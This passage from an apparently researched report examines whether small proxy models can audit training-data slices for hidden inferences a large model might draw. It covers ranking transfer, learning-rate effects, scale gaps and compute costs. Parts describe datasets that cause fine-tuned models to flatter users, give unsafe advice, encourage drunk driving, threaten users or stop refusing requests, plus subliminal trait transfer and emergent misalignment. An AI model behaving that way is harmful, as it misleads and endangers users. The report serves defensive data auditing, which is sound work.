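Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) have since raised the figure above 85%, using about 1/100,000 of the target's compute. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, they measured how often a proxy's five most likely guesses included the next word fragment of a worked solution, giving more weight to common fragments. They picked this measure as the best of 80 using the same 25 corpora, so it may do less well on new ones.

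AllenAI has also examined how small a proxy can be for choosing how to mix sources. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) trained proxies and one-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures and compared their average scores over 52 tasks. Proxies with at least 15 million parameters had a rank correlation above 0.89 with the large models, compared with 0.73 for one-million-parameter proxies. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.89 means ordering about 85% of pairs correctly, which is broadly in line with the other results. *RegMix* had reported a 97% correlation with proxies it described as having one million parameters, though they seem to have had closer to 15 million in total.

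All these rankings are for target models of about one billion parameters. The four-billion-parameter proxy in the depot example is larger than that, which is reassuring about its ability to learn, but the rankings don't show how well such a proxy would predict a model hundreds of times its size.

### Rankings that change with the learning rate

*DataDecide* used the same training settings for every corpus at a given model size, but developers adjust the settings to suit their data before a large run. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that a proxy should predict which corpus will be best after that adjustment. They compared DCLM, a widely used web corpus, with a version more strictly stripped of repeated text. At one ordinary learning rate, a 125-million-parameter model did better on the original, in both loss and benchmark scores,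 but at a slightly higher rate it did better on the stricter version.

The reason is easiest to see in a single training step. Let ℓ be the loss on the training data, ℓ_val the loss on the test text and η the learning rate. The step changes the test loss by approximately

Δℓ_val ≈ −η ∇ℓ_val · ∇ℓ + (η²/2) ∇ℓᵀ H ∇ℓ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the test loss. The first term is the benefit of moving in a direction that suits the test text. The second comes from the curvature of the loss, and can cancel the benefit if the step is too long. Because it grows with the square of η, it hardly matters at low learning rates and can dominate at high ones.

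Suppose, using invented numbers, that corpus A changes the loss by −3η + 2η² and corpus B by −2η + 0.5η². At η = 0.1, A lowers the loss by 0.28 and B by 0.195, so A is better. At η = 1, A lowers it by 1 and B by 1.5, so B is better. The order switches at η = 2/3.

Wang, Wu and colleagues therefore propose training proxies with a very low learning rate, so that the first term decides the ranking. They tested this on 23 data recipes that varied in sources, filtering and deduplication, and tuned the large models separately for each recipe. At standard learning rates, the rankings from three kinds of proxy with 70 to 125 million parameters had correlations below 0.75 with the ranking from a larger GPT-2 model. At much lower rates, the correlations rose above 0.92 for all three. They recommend rates of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, compared with a standard 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the smallest GPT-2. The study took more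 than 20,000 training runs.

They also proved a version of the result for random-feature models, a simplified kind of network in which only the last layer learns. If such a model is wide enough and its learning rate low enough, it will very probably rank two datasets in the same order as an infinitely wide one. Real language models are more complicated, so the experiments are stronger evidence that the method works.

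A very low learning rate may not suit a slice audit. It keeps the weights close to where they started, so each document affects the result almost independently of the others, according to how well its gradient matches that of the test text. This is good for comparing corpora, but a proxy whose weights barely change may never learn a specific fact, such as where Depot 4471 is. An auditor could use a low rate to find slices worth examining and an ordinary rate to train the proxies they will question, but nobody appears to have tested this. The auditor can at least repeat the important runs at two or three learning rates and distrust any result that appears at only one.

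### Fine-tuning and repeated data

Wang, Wu and colleagues studied only pretraining with a single pass over the data, whereas a slice audit fine-tunes an existing model and may repeat or paraphrase the same records. There is less evidence for that setting. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) ranked seven fine-tuning recipes with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, then with a seven-billion-parameter one. The smaller model ordered 17 of the 21 pairs (81%) as the larger one did, which is close to the *DataDecide* figure but comes from very few recipes.

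The order can also reverse. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, fine-tuned models on solutions that two stronger models had written to the same mathematics problems. One dataset contained the solutions to which the model being trained assigned the highest probability, and the other contained those to which it assigned the lowest. After one pass through the data, the more likely solutions gave better results on nearly every benchmark at every model size. After five passes, the larger models mostly did better with the less likely ones. The table shows on how many of the ten benchmarks each dataset gave the better result.

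| Model | Likelier solutions won | Less likely solutions won | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 1 | 9 | 0 |

These models differ in more than size, so the fairest comparison is between the two Qwen3 models, which also show the reversal. Some of the margins are small, and each score is the best of 20 checkpoints. Dang and colleagues think small models tend to copy unfamiliar solutions superficially, while larger ones can learn the reasoning in them. If so, the harder a slice is to learn from, the less useful a small proxy will be for predicting how a large model responds to it.

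Repetition can also alter the ranking during pretraining. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) varied how often models saw the same data derived from Wikipedia. A 35-million-parameter model had a lower loss with 36 repetitions than with 24, but at 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions gave the lower loss by 0.139 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss). Using a proxy nearly half the size of its target can therefore still lead to the wrong choice of repetition count. With larger models, *AutoData* (2026) found that data recipes discovered with a small proxy lowered loss in networks of up to 20 layers but gave no clear advantage at 24.

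### Agreement on loss and agreement on inferences

An auditor could rank corpora perfectly by loss and still not know what a large model would infer from them. Suppose a test set contains 100,000 word fragments, five of which depend on knowing that Depot 4471 is in Cairo. When a large model makes the inference, its probability for those five rises from 1% to 90%. Its loss on each falls by ln 90, or about 4.5 nats, but its average loss over the test set falls by 0.0002 nats. The gap in loss between 24 and 36 repetitions was about 600 times as large. A small model that missed the inference entirely could therefore still rank every corpus in the same order as the large one.

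Similarly, in *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-4 predicted new coin flips no better than GPT-3.5 but answered questions about the coins' biases better. Loss on general text can be a poor guide even to broad abilities. Among 18 models from six families, Patel and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between loss on web text and accuracy on difficult reasoning benchmarks. They compared different models, so their result doesn't contradict the strong correlations across training data, but it shows how much two models with similar losses can differ in reasoning ability.

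Small and large models can also differ sharply in whether they learn a particular set of facts. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with web text and trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. With the mixture held fixed, models below a certain size memorised almost none of the biographies, while above that size accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%. Longer training barely helped the models below that size. When biographies made up 20% of the data, a 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

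Gu and colleagues' explanation is that a model has limited capacity and uses it where doing so reduces the overall loss most. A small model gains more from learning common patterns in web text than from storing rare facts. Once a larger model has learned those patterns, the facts become worth storing. They conclude that a small model's performance on a small part of the data may provide "little to no predictive signal" about larger models.

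This is a further reason to keep slices narrow. Without the web text taking up capacity, the amount a model memorises should grow steadily with its size, as it did in earlier experiments on biographies alone. A proxy trained only on freight records may therefore learn them even if it would fail to learn the same records in a large mixed slice. But the biographies stated every fact outright, so the models did not have to infer anything.

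## Inferences that small proxies miss

When a proxy answers the probes no better than the control proxies, the slice may be harmless, or the proxy may be too weak to make an inference that the target model would make. Planting records for an imaginary sixth depot shows whether the proxy can make one inference of that kind, but not what more a model a hundred times larger could infer.

### Equal fit, unequal inference

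The most direct evidence for this risk is the comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Connecting the Dots*. GPT-4 answered questions about the latents better on all four shared tasks, but only on Locations did it also fit the data better, with a typical error on new distances of about 180 km instead of 280. An auditor using GPT-3.5 as a proxy for GPT-4 on the other three tasks would have found nothing wrong with its training, and would still have underestimated what GPT-4 infers. (One sentence in an appendix credits GPT-3.5 with the better answers, but the main text and the detailed results contradict it.)

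In the Coins task, GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether a coin was fair or biased, GPT-3.5 could not tell the two kinds apart, while GPT-4 did very well. But GPT-3.5 had learned something about the biases, because it beat the baseline on questions that depended only on which side a coin favoured, such as how much to bet on heads. The two models did equally well on the hardest question, whether the bias was 0.7 or 0.8. An auditor who tested GPT-3.5 only by asking "Is this coin biased?" would therefore have cleared the data, though asking which side was likelier would have revealed what the model had learned. The researchers think GPT-4's better general reasoning explains part of its advantage. If so, a small proxy may sometimes store the evidence but be unable to use it in an answer.

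After comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, the researchers concluded only that this kind of inference may improve with scale, and they recommended testing it within a single model family. OpenAI has not published the design of either model, and the two may differ in architecture and fine-tuning method as well as size. The researchers had also chosen the training settings by experimenting on GPT-3.5 alone, and they ran fewer copies of GPT-4, for example eight compared with 24 in Coins.

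Their own small test of that kind gave a mixed result. They fine-tuned the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on Parity Learning, ten times each. The larger model did better when it had to use a variable's value, for example to work out which of two words a program would print. But the smaller model did better when asked directly for the value, which is the most obvious test for an auditor to choose, so here it would have been the better detector.

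*Latent Taxonomies* (2026) found that larger models generalised less than smaller ones from the same data, the opposite of what an auditor would expect. It continued the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 models with one to seven billion, on new facts about properties that members of a category share. It then measured how strongly the models generalised along the taxonomy, much as someone who learns a fact about robins and sparrows might expect it to hold for other birds. The smallest model in each family showed some of the strongest effects. Larger models may generalise less because they memorise the individual facts so quickly that they gain little from finding the pattern behind them.

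If that explanation is right, a small proxy could also flag inferences that the target model would not make. According to the paper, though, larger models should generalise when the data support the pattern well enough, as a corpus with thousands of relevant documents might. The paper's models are also small, and generalising a property to a related thing is a different task from combining hundreds of noisy distances. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a larger model makes every inference a smaller one does.

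### Side effects found with a 1.7-billion-parameter model

Ye and colleagues ran the largest test of whether effects found in a small model also appear in bigger ones. They searched for datasets with unexpected side effects on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, then fine-tuned five other models on the results: Llama 3.2 with one and three billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion. Of the 6,575 datasets, 72% had the intended effect on all five models, and 82% had it on the 14-billion-parameter model, which is eight times the size of the original. The figure was above 90% for the Llama models, which suggests that the effects don't depend much on the model family. However, success varied widely by behaviour. Of the datasets that made a model talk as if it lived in the 19th century, 85% worked on all five models, compared with 55% of those that made it encourage drunk driving.

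Effects that were hard to foresee transferred less often. Three language models read each dataset and picked, from the list of eight behaviours, the one they expected it to cause. When they picked correctly, 84% of the datasets worked on all five models, but when none of the three did, only 53% worked on all five. These are the cases an audit is for, since a developer could catch the others by having a language model read the data. (The rate for any single target would be higher than 53%, because a dataset that failed on just one of the five models counts as a failure here.)

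The standard for transfer was also low. As in the original search, a dataset only had to raise the behaviour significantly above the model's own base rate, and many effects were weak. One dataset counted as making the small model threaten its users, although only three of 96 test answers showed any sign of a threat. Ye and colleagues later found that fine-tuning on ordinary data was enough to pass this test for some behaviours, so some of the apparent transfer may be an effect of fine-tuning in general.

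For a follow-up collection, they used a stricter rule. A dataset's score had to be more than three standard deviations above the average for 40 models they had fine-tuned on random samples of ordinary data. They then retrained the same small model on 540 datasets from the new collection. Only 66% passed the stricter rule again, and 75% passed the original one. The follow-up covers more behaviours and uses a different judge, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 82%. But they suggest that when an effect fails to appear in a second model, the cause is sometimes chance in a single training run rather than a difference between the models.

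The study included only datasets that affected the small model, so it does not measure how many effects a small model misses. The 82% is the share of the small model's effects that also appear in the large one. An auditor who finds no effect in a small model needs to know what share of the large model's effects also appear in the small one.

A small model can have a high transfer rate and still miss most of the datasets that affect a large model. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 datasets affect the small model and that 82 of those also affect the large one, which is a transfer rate of 82%. If 90 datasets affect the large model in total, the small one has missed eight of them, or 9%. If 410 do, it has missed 328, or 80%.

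Ye and colleagues describe fine-tuning the other models on every candidate dataset, including 2,544 that did not enter the final collection. Counting how many of these rejected datasets affected the larger models would give a first estimate of how many datasets the small model missed. That estimate would probably be too low, because two of the four search methods had adapted their datasets to the small model, and a dataset that works only on large models had little chance of being found.

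A fairly simple shift in a model's general manner can make it apologise too much or stop refusing certain requests. To infer that a depot is in Cairo, however, the model has to combine many documents and connect the result with what it knows about geography. The gap between small and large models could easily be wider for this second kind of learning.

### Proxies from a different family

A proxy may also start from different weights than its target. This matters most in subliminal learning, in which a "teacher" model passes a trait to a "student" model through text that does not mention the trait. For example, a student fine-tuned on number sequences written by a teacher with a favourite animal comes to prefer the same animal. Alex Cloud and colleagues, who described the effect in 2025, did not observe it when teacher and student had different base models. This is probably because the numbers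 carry faint traces of the teacher's weights, and training on them moves a student towards the teacher only if both started from the same weights.

If a developer fine-tunes its model on text that an earlier fine-tune of the same model wrote, a proxy from another family might show no effect, even if the proxy is large. A proxy could also show an effect that the developer's model would not, if a model related to the proxy wrote part of the corpus. The problem is smaller for a model trained from scratch, because its starting weights are new.

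Some hidden traits do cross between model families. In one of Ye and colleagues' methods, a teacher model with a trait answers ordinary prompts, and filters then remove every answer found to hint at the trait. Neither of their teachers, GPT-4.1 and a version of Qwen3.5, shared a base model with the small Qwen3 student. Even so, 84% of the datasets made this way reached the final collection. The answers presumably contained cues, such as tone or choice of detail, that the filters missed and that a model from any family could pick up.

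Learning aggregate content should depend less on shared weights than learning subliminal traits does, because the evidence is in what the documents mean. Any model that knows where London, Nairobi and Cairo are could in principle use the distances. The model family still matters if only one of the two models knows the relevant concept, so the auditor first checks that the proxy knows about koshari.

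Two models that show the same effect may have learned it from different documents. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families on bad advice about cars, careers or education. Every model began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then used gradients to score how much each of the 5,900 training examples contributed to this effect, and checked the scores by removing examples and retraining with 12 seeds.

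A seven-billion-parameter OLMo model was trained on career advice, and about 45% of its answers to the test questions were harmful. Removing a random fifth of the training examples hardly changed this. Removing the highest-scoring fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the lowest-scoring fifth raised it to almost 55%. The scores therefore helped identify which examples contributed more to the harmful answers, although training on only the low-scoring examples still produced a harmful model.

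Scores from other models worked less well. When the researchers used scores from a Qwen or Llama model to choose which examples to remove from OLMo's training data, the gap between the two kinds of removal was mostly smaller. The rank correlation between two different models' scores was usually between 0.3 and 0.6 on car advice, and sometimes negative on career and education advice. Two training runs of the same model gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so noise alone does not explain the disagreement. Choosing a model from the same family did not clearly help, since the best substitute scores sometimes came from another family.

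This is less encouraging than the image-classifier results of Khaddaj and colleagues, where scores from much smaller networks worked almost as well as the large network's own. A proxy may therefore be more reliable for auditing a whole slice than for identifying which documents in it are responsible. A developer who deletes the 400 documents that most influenced the proxy could leave behind the ones the target model would learn from.

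### Fitting a trend across model sizes

An auditor who can't afford a proxy as large as the target can train several smaller ones and extend the trend. In an invented example, proxies with 1, 4 and 16 billion parameters give Cairo a probability of 25%, 30% and 36% after training on the freight records. A straight line through these probabilities would eventually pass 100%, so the auditor fits the line to the log-odds instead, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are −1.10, −0.85 and −0.58. They rise by about 0.26 with each fourfold increase in size. At 256 billion parameters, the line reaches −0.06, which corresponds to a probability of 49%.

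The uncertainty grows quickly beyond the measured sizes. If each of the three figures is an average of five runs that vary as much as those in the depot example, the 95% interval for the prediction is about 38% to 59%. That assumes the true relationship is exactly a straight line. The auditor also has to fit a line to the control proxies, because a larger model may favour Cairo more even without the records. (For choosing between corpora, Magnusson and colleagues found that extrapolating from several sizes was no better than using one size with the same compute.)

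Extrapolation fails if the ability to make the inference appears suddenly at a certain size, as recall of the invented biographies did in Gu and colleagues' experiments. If all three proxies are below such a threshold, they might give Cairo 22%, 21% and 22%. The fitted line would be nearly flat and predict about 22% for the target model, even if the real figure were 90%. More runs at the same three sizes would make the auditor more confident in this prediction without correcting it.

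Such a jump can come from gradual improvement. Suppose an inference takes five steps, all of which must succeed, and a model completes each with probability q. If q rises from 30% to 50%, 70% and 95% as models get larger, the chance of completing all five rises from 0.2% to 3%, 17% and 77%. An auditor who checks only the final answer will rarely see the inference succeed at the two smallest sizes, even though each step is becoming more reliable.

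It therefore helps to test the intermediate steps where possible. For the depot, the auditor could measure how well each proxy predicts distances to new cities, and whether it can name the right continent and then the right country. If these scores improve with size while the score for Cairo stays flat, a larger proxy is worth training. But an auditor looking for an unknown latent can't run these tests, because they won't know what the steps are.

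### Predicting one behaviour from another

Another form of extrapolation predicts an effect that is harder to find from one that is easy to measure. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* on five models from four families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on answers about one subject, such as medicine, that gave unsafe advice or flattered the user. They then measured how often the models behaved the same way on that subject and on others, such as home repairs. They repeated this with many training settings.

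For each pair of subjects, the results lay close to a single line after a probit transformation:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in).

Here p_in is the rate of the behaviour on the training subject, p_out is the rate on the other subject, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time should then give unsafe advice about home repairs 31% of the time. If the medical rate is 90%, the predicted rate for home repairs is 61%. With all five models pooled, the line explained at least 90% of the variance for each of the 14 pairs in the main comparison.

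Predictions for a new model were less accurate. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted each line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The median R² was 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe advice. For unsafe advice, R² was negative in seven of 50 tests, so the held-out model's own average would have been a better guess than the line. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both behaviours. Some of the failures came from one OLMo model, in which unsafe behaviour learned from sports advice spread much less to medical advice than in the other models.

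The method is of limited use before the target model exists. To predict the target's p_out, the auditor needs its p_in, which can be measured only by training the target on the data. A developer could use the line after a training run to estimate how far a known problem has spread, but by then the proxy is unnecessary. The models also cover only a twofold range of sizes, so the shared lines are better evidence of similarity between families than between small and very large models.

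For aggregate content, a comparable line would predict a model's answers about a latent from how well the model fits held-out records. The comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggests that no such line would hold across models.

An auditor who puts a LoRA adapter only on late layers could miss an effect that full training would produce. In the experiments, unsafe behaviour spread to other subjects less when the researchers updated only the last three layers of a model than when they updated only the first three. They compared runs in which the behaviour was equally common on the training subject. Where that rate was at least 50%, updating the last layers gave a median rate on other subjects that was 28 percentage points lower. LoRA on all layers seems safer in this respect, since its slopes in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model differed from those of full fine-tuning by at most 0.13. However,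 that result is for behaviours, and in Wang and colleagues' work, models with adapters on all layers failed to infer latents that models with single-layer adapters could.

### The value of a clean result

Bayes' rule shows how much an auditor should change their mind after testing a slice with a weak proxy. Suppose that 5% of slices would lead the target model to a worrying inference, and that the proxy flags half of these dangerous slices and 5% of the harmless ones. In a corpus of 2,000 slices, the proxy flags 50 of the 100 dangerous slices and 95 of the 1,900 harmless ones. The probability that a flagged slice is dangerous is therefore 50/145, or about 34%.

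Of the 1,855 slices the proxy leaves unflagged, 50 (about 3%) are dangerous. So a positive result raises the probability of danger from 5% to 34%, while a negative result lowers it only to about 3%. The table shows how these probabilities change with the proxy's detection rate, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Dangerous slices detected | Probability of danger if flagged | Probability of danger if not flagged | Dangerous slices missed, out of 100 |
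|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 4.2% | 80 |
| 50% | 34% | 2.7% | 50 |
| 80% | 46% | 1.1% | 20 |
| 95% | 50% | 0.3% | 5 |

The small percentages for unflagged slices can be misleading. Most slices were harmless, so the probability of danger would be low even without a test. A developer who trains the target model on all 1,855 unflagged slices still includes 50 dangerous ones.

Repeating the test helps much more with positive results than with negative ones. If the auditor retrains the same proxy with new seeds on the 145 flagged slices, most of the false alarms that arose by chance should disappear. If real effects always repeat and 5% of the false alarms do, about 55 slices stay flagged and 91% of them are dangerous. (This would not remove cases in which the small model makes an inference that the target would not, as *Latent Taxonomies* suggests can happen.)

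A second clean result from the same proxy may add nothing. If each run independently had a 50% chance of missing a dangerous slice, two clean results would lower the probability of danger to 1.4%. But if the proxy misses a slice because it is too weak, it will miss that slice every time, and the probability would stay at 2.8%, the same as after one clean result. A second proxy should therefore differ from the first in a way that might change what it infers, for example by being larger, coming from another family or having its adapter on different layers.

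The 50% detection rate is an assumption, but an auditor could estimate the actual rate. They would write a few hundred small sets of documents, each implying a known latent, and fine-tune an existing large model on them. Of the latents the large model inferred, they would count how many the small proxy also inferred. Because this test starts from the large model's inferences, it measures the share that Ye and colleagues' design leaves out. If the large model inferred 100 latents and the proxy inferred 50 of them, the estimated detection rate would be 50%, with a 95% interval of about 40% to 60%.

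Such an estimate applies only to the kinds of latent that the auditor planted and to the large model used in the test, which may be weaker than the target. If the target can make inferences that no existing model can, the auditor has nothing to compare the proxy with, and the true detection rate could be well below 50%.

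## What a slice audit costs

Larger proxies, repeated runs and planted latents would each make an audit more reliable but take more computing. The main limit on how much an auditor can do is the computing needed for training, which is about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token.

### One training run

For each token, a model multiplies a number by nearly every parameter and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Training also works out how the loss depends on each layer's inputs and how it depends on the weights. Each of these calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the first, so the total is six. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about

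C ≈ 6ND

operations. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, derives the rule this way. It ignores attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another, because attention typically took less than 10% of the computing. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) reports that the constant usually falls between 5 and 8. Repeated text counts every time the model sees it, as the version of the formula for fine-tuning in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) makes explicit. Four passes over a slice, or one pass over four wordings of it, cost four times as much as a single pass.

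Fine-tuning a proxy with 1.7 billion parameters for one pass over a slice of 10 million tokens takes 6 × 1.7 × 10⁹ × 10⁷, or about 10¹⁷, operations. An A100, an Nvidia chip common in data centres, can do at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ per second at the usual 16-bit precision. At 40% of that speed, the run takes just under 14 minutes.

Judging by published timings, 40% of peak speed is within the normal range. The training runs in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) reached about 53.5% of the peak speed of the H100, the A100's successor. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) reports around 1,000 H100-hours for training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on roughly 100 billion tokens, which works out to 22% of peak. The example run would take 10 minutes at the higher rate and 25 at the lower.

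Very small proxies save less time than the rule suggests, because they use the hardware less efficiently. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), a 14-million-parameter model took 320 A100-hours to train and a 410-million-parameter model took 2,730. The larger model had 29 times as many parameters but took only 8.5 times as long. This comparison assumes that both models saw the same amount of text, as the original models in this series did.

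LoRA reduces the arithmetic by almost a third. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) counts the steps for an n × n weight matrix, where a step is one multiplication and one addition. Full fine-tuning takes n² steps to compute the layer's output, n² to pass the gradient back to its input and n² to compute the gradient of the weights. LoRA freezes the weights and so skips the last of these, but its two thin matrices of rank r add 6nr steps. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and rank 16, the ratio is

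(2n² + 6nr) / 3n² ≈ 67%.

LoRA saves less computation if it needs more training to learn the same thing. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), a small Qwen3 model needed 1.56 times as many updates with a rank-8 adapter as with full fine-tuning to reach the same stage, and 1.13 times as many with a rank-64 adapter. The adapters used 95% and 85% as much total computation as full fine-tuning, though each figure rests on a single run. Fewer operations also don't guarantee a faster run, as the title of *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025) suggests. LoRA's saving in memory may matter more to an auditor. According to Thinking Machines, full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many chips as sampling from the same model, while LoRA needs only slightly more than sampling.

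### Putting and grading the probes

Running a trained model takes about 2N operations per token, a third of the compute needed for training, as *DATE-LM* (2025) notes. Suppose the auditor gives the proxy 50 multiple-choice probes of 100 tokens each, with the options in all 120 orders. Processing these 600,000 tokens adds 2% to the compute used to train on the slice. Sampling 100 free answers of 200 tokens to each probe would add about 3%, or more in practice, because generating text one token at a time uses a chip less efficiently. With LoRA, a single server can keep many adapters in memory and sample from all of them together.

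Grading free-form answers can take more compute than training the proxy. The evolutionary search by Ye and colleagues fine-tuned their small model on about 190,000 datasets and tested each result with 75 to 96 prompts, producing roughly 15 million answers. On an A100 running at 40% of its peak speed, the fine-tuning would take about 900 hours even if every example had the maximum length of 1,024 tokens. At the same speed, grading would take about 2,100 hours if their first judge, which had 31 billion parameters, processed 1,000 tokens per answer. They saved money by giving a more expensive judge only the answers from the 9,119 candidate datasets that their four search methods produced. An auditor can save more with probes that need no judge, such as multiple-choice questions or questions whose answer is a city's name.

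### One pass over a corpus, and many

A trillion-token corpus contains 100,000 slices of 10 million tokens. Training the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy once on each takes about 23,000 A100-hours, or $46,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. LoRA could reduce this to about 15,000 hours.

The more useful comparison for a developer is with the cost of training the target model. If the auditor makes m runs, each on a fraction α of the corpus, the audit takes m × 6 × N_proxy × αD operations. One training of the target on the same corpus takes 6 × N_target × D. The ratio is

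audit cost / target cost = m × α × (N_proxy / N_target).

If the target uses only some of its parameters on each token, N_target counts only the parameters used. The table shows the formula's results for a proxy 1% of the target's size, without the saving from LoRA.

| Design | Cost relative to training the target |
|---|---|
| One run on each slice | 1% |
| One run on each slice of 45 random partitions | 45% |
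| Ten runs per slice in five wordings, as for the depot | 50% |
| 150 runs on random halves of the corpus | 75% |
| Leaving out each of 1,000 slices in turn | 1,000% |

In the trillion-token example, the target would have 170 billion parameters, and training it once would take 2.3 million A100-hours. Fine-tuning on the 150 random halves, enough to find about six of the ten evidence slices in the earlier example, would take 1.7 million.

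The formula also shows that smaller subsets allow more runs for the same money. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 image classifiers on halves of their data, 750,000 on fifths and 1.5 million on tenths, so the total amount of data processed was the same at each subset size.

LoRA would not make the runs on half the corpus cheaper, because an adapter can't store that much information. As a rough guide, Thinking Machines cites an estimate that networks can store two bits per parameter and notes that memorising text takes about one bit per token. A rank-16 adapter on every layer of the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model has about 17 million parameters, so it could store about 35 million bits. That is enough for a slice of 10 million tokens, but half of a trillion-token corpus would need 500 billion bits, about 14,000 times what the adapter could store. Learning general patterns takes less capacity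 than memorising every word, but almost certainly not that much less.

Developers who use proxies to choose training data save more than this formula allows because they also train the proxies on less text, as Khaddaj and colleagues did. An auditor who did the same would have to leave out documents, any of which might be part of the evidence.

Even so, a single pass would take little compute by the standards of existing research on training data, about 7,200 H100-hours at 40% of peak speed. The 15 data experiments in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* took 23,700 H100-hours. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) used an estimated 80,000 H100-hours to train over 70 models with 1.71 billion parameters and compare ways of filtering web text. Magnusson and colleagues trained their 75 largest models, each with about one billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each.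 By the 6ND rule, this took more than four times as many operations as the single pass would.

For a small developer, the audit would take a lot of compute relative to training the model. According to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a summary of Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), experiments and debugging for the language model SmolLM3 used over 160,000 GPU-hours, more than half as many as its final training run on 11 trillion tokens. SmolLM3 has only three billion parameters, so one pass over its corpus with a 1.7-billion-parameter proxy would have used 57% as much compute as the final run.

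### Fine-tuning data and pretraining data

Fine-tuning sets are usually small enough for a thorough audit. For example, a set might have 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, on which the target will train for three passes. The same training with the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy takes 20 minutes on an A100, and 150 runs on random halves of the set take about 26 hours.

The auditor may not need a small proxy. The same 150 runs on a 70-billion-parameter target take about 1,050 A100-hours, or five and a half days on eight chips if memory allows. That is 75 times the compute needed to fine-tune the target once, which is only 14 A100-hours. Training the target directly avoids the hardest problem in auditing pretraining data, which is knowing whether a small model's inferences carry over to a large one.

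Researchers already run experiments of this kind on a large scale. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) reports 1,070 fine-tuning runs, 11 of which failed for lack of memory. Some runs left out one of ten datasets at a time, for three models, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The study measured task performance, but an auditor could test the same models with probes.

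Developers pretrain leading models on tens of trillions of tokens. A single pass over 30 trillion tokens with the small proxy would take about 680,000 A100-hours. A large developer could afford that, but could hardly afford the ten runs and five wordings that gave a clear answer about Depot 4471. Auditors can repeat the test that many times only on slices they have sampled or nominated.

An auditor can nominate slices by building them around a feared conclusion or by picking them out with a check that needs no training. Testing 200 nominated slices as in the depot example, at 10 million tokens each, would take about 2,300 A100-hours. Random sampling instead estimates how common slices that show an effect are. If none of 1,000 sampled slices shows an effect, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all slices would show one when tested with this proxy. In a corpus of 100,000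 slices, about 300 could still show one.

### Dividing a fixed budget

With a fixed number of GPU-hours, using a larger proxy, doing more repeat runs or covering more of the corpus leaves fewer hours for the other two. The table shows four ways to use about 23,000 A100-hours on the trillion-token corpus.

| Proxy parameters | Runs per slice | Slices covered | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 1 | 100,000 | 100% |
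| 1.7 billion | 10 | 10,000 | 10% |
| 14 billion | 1 | 12,000 | 12% |
| 14 billion | 10 | 1,200 | 1.2% |

When the auditor has no idea where to look, the expected share of dangerous slices found is the share covered times the proxy's detection rate. If the small proxy detects only 10% of dangerous slices, covering the whole corpus finds 10% of them. The larger proxy covers 12% of the corpus, so it would have to detect 82% to match that. Coverage is therefore usually the better use of compute in a blind search, unless the small proxy can't make the inference at all. For a nominated slice, coverage no longer matters and the larger proxy is worth the extra compute. The gains from size diminish, at least for ranking corpora, where Magnusson and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in compute improved decisions by roughly the same amount.

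Averaging repeated runs reduces noise, but slowly. The five runs on the real depot slice had a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points. Averaging five runs cuts this to 2.1 points, and averaging 20 cuts it to about 1. Other researchers have saved compute by limiting repeats. *The FineWeb Datasets* trained two models per version of the data. Magnusson and colleagues trained three per corpus, but for all but the largest model size they stopped the second and third runs after a quarter of the target compute budget. An auditor who stops runs early may miss an inference that a model makes only after training on the whole slice.

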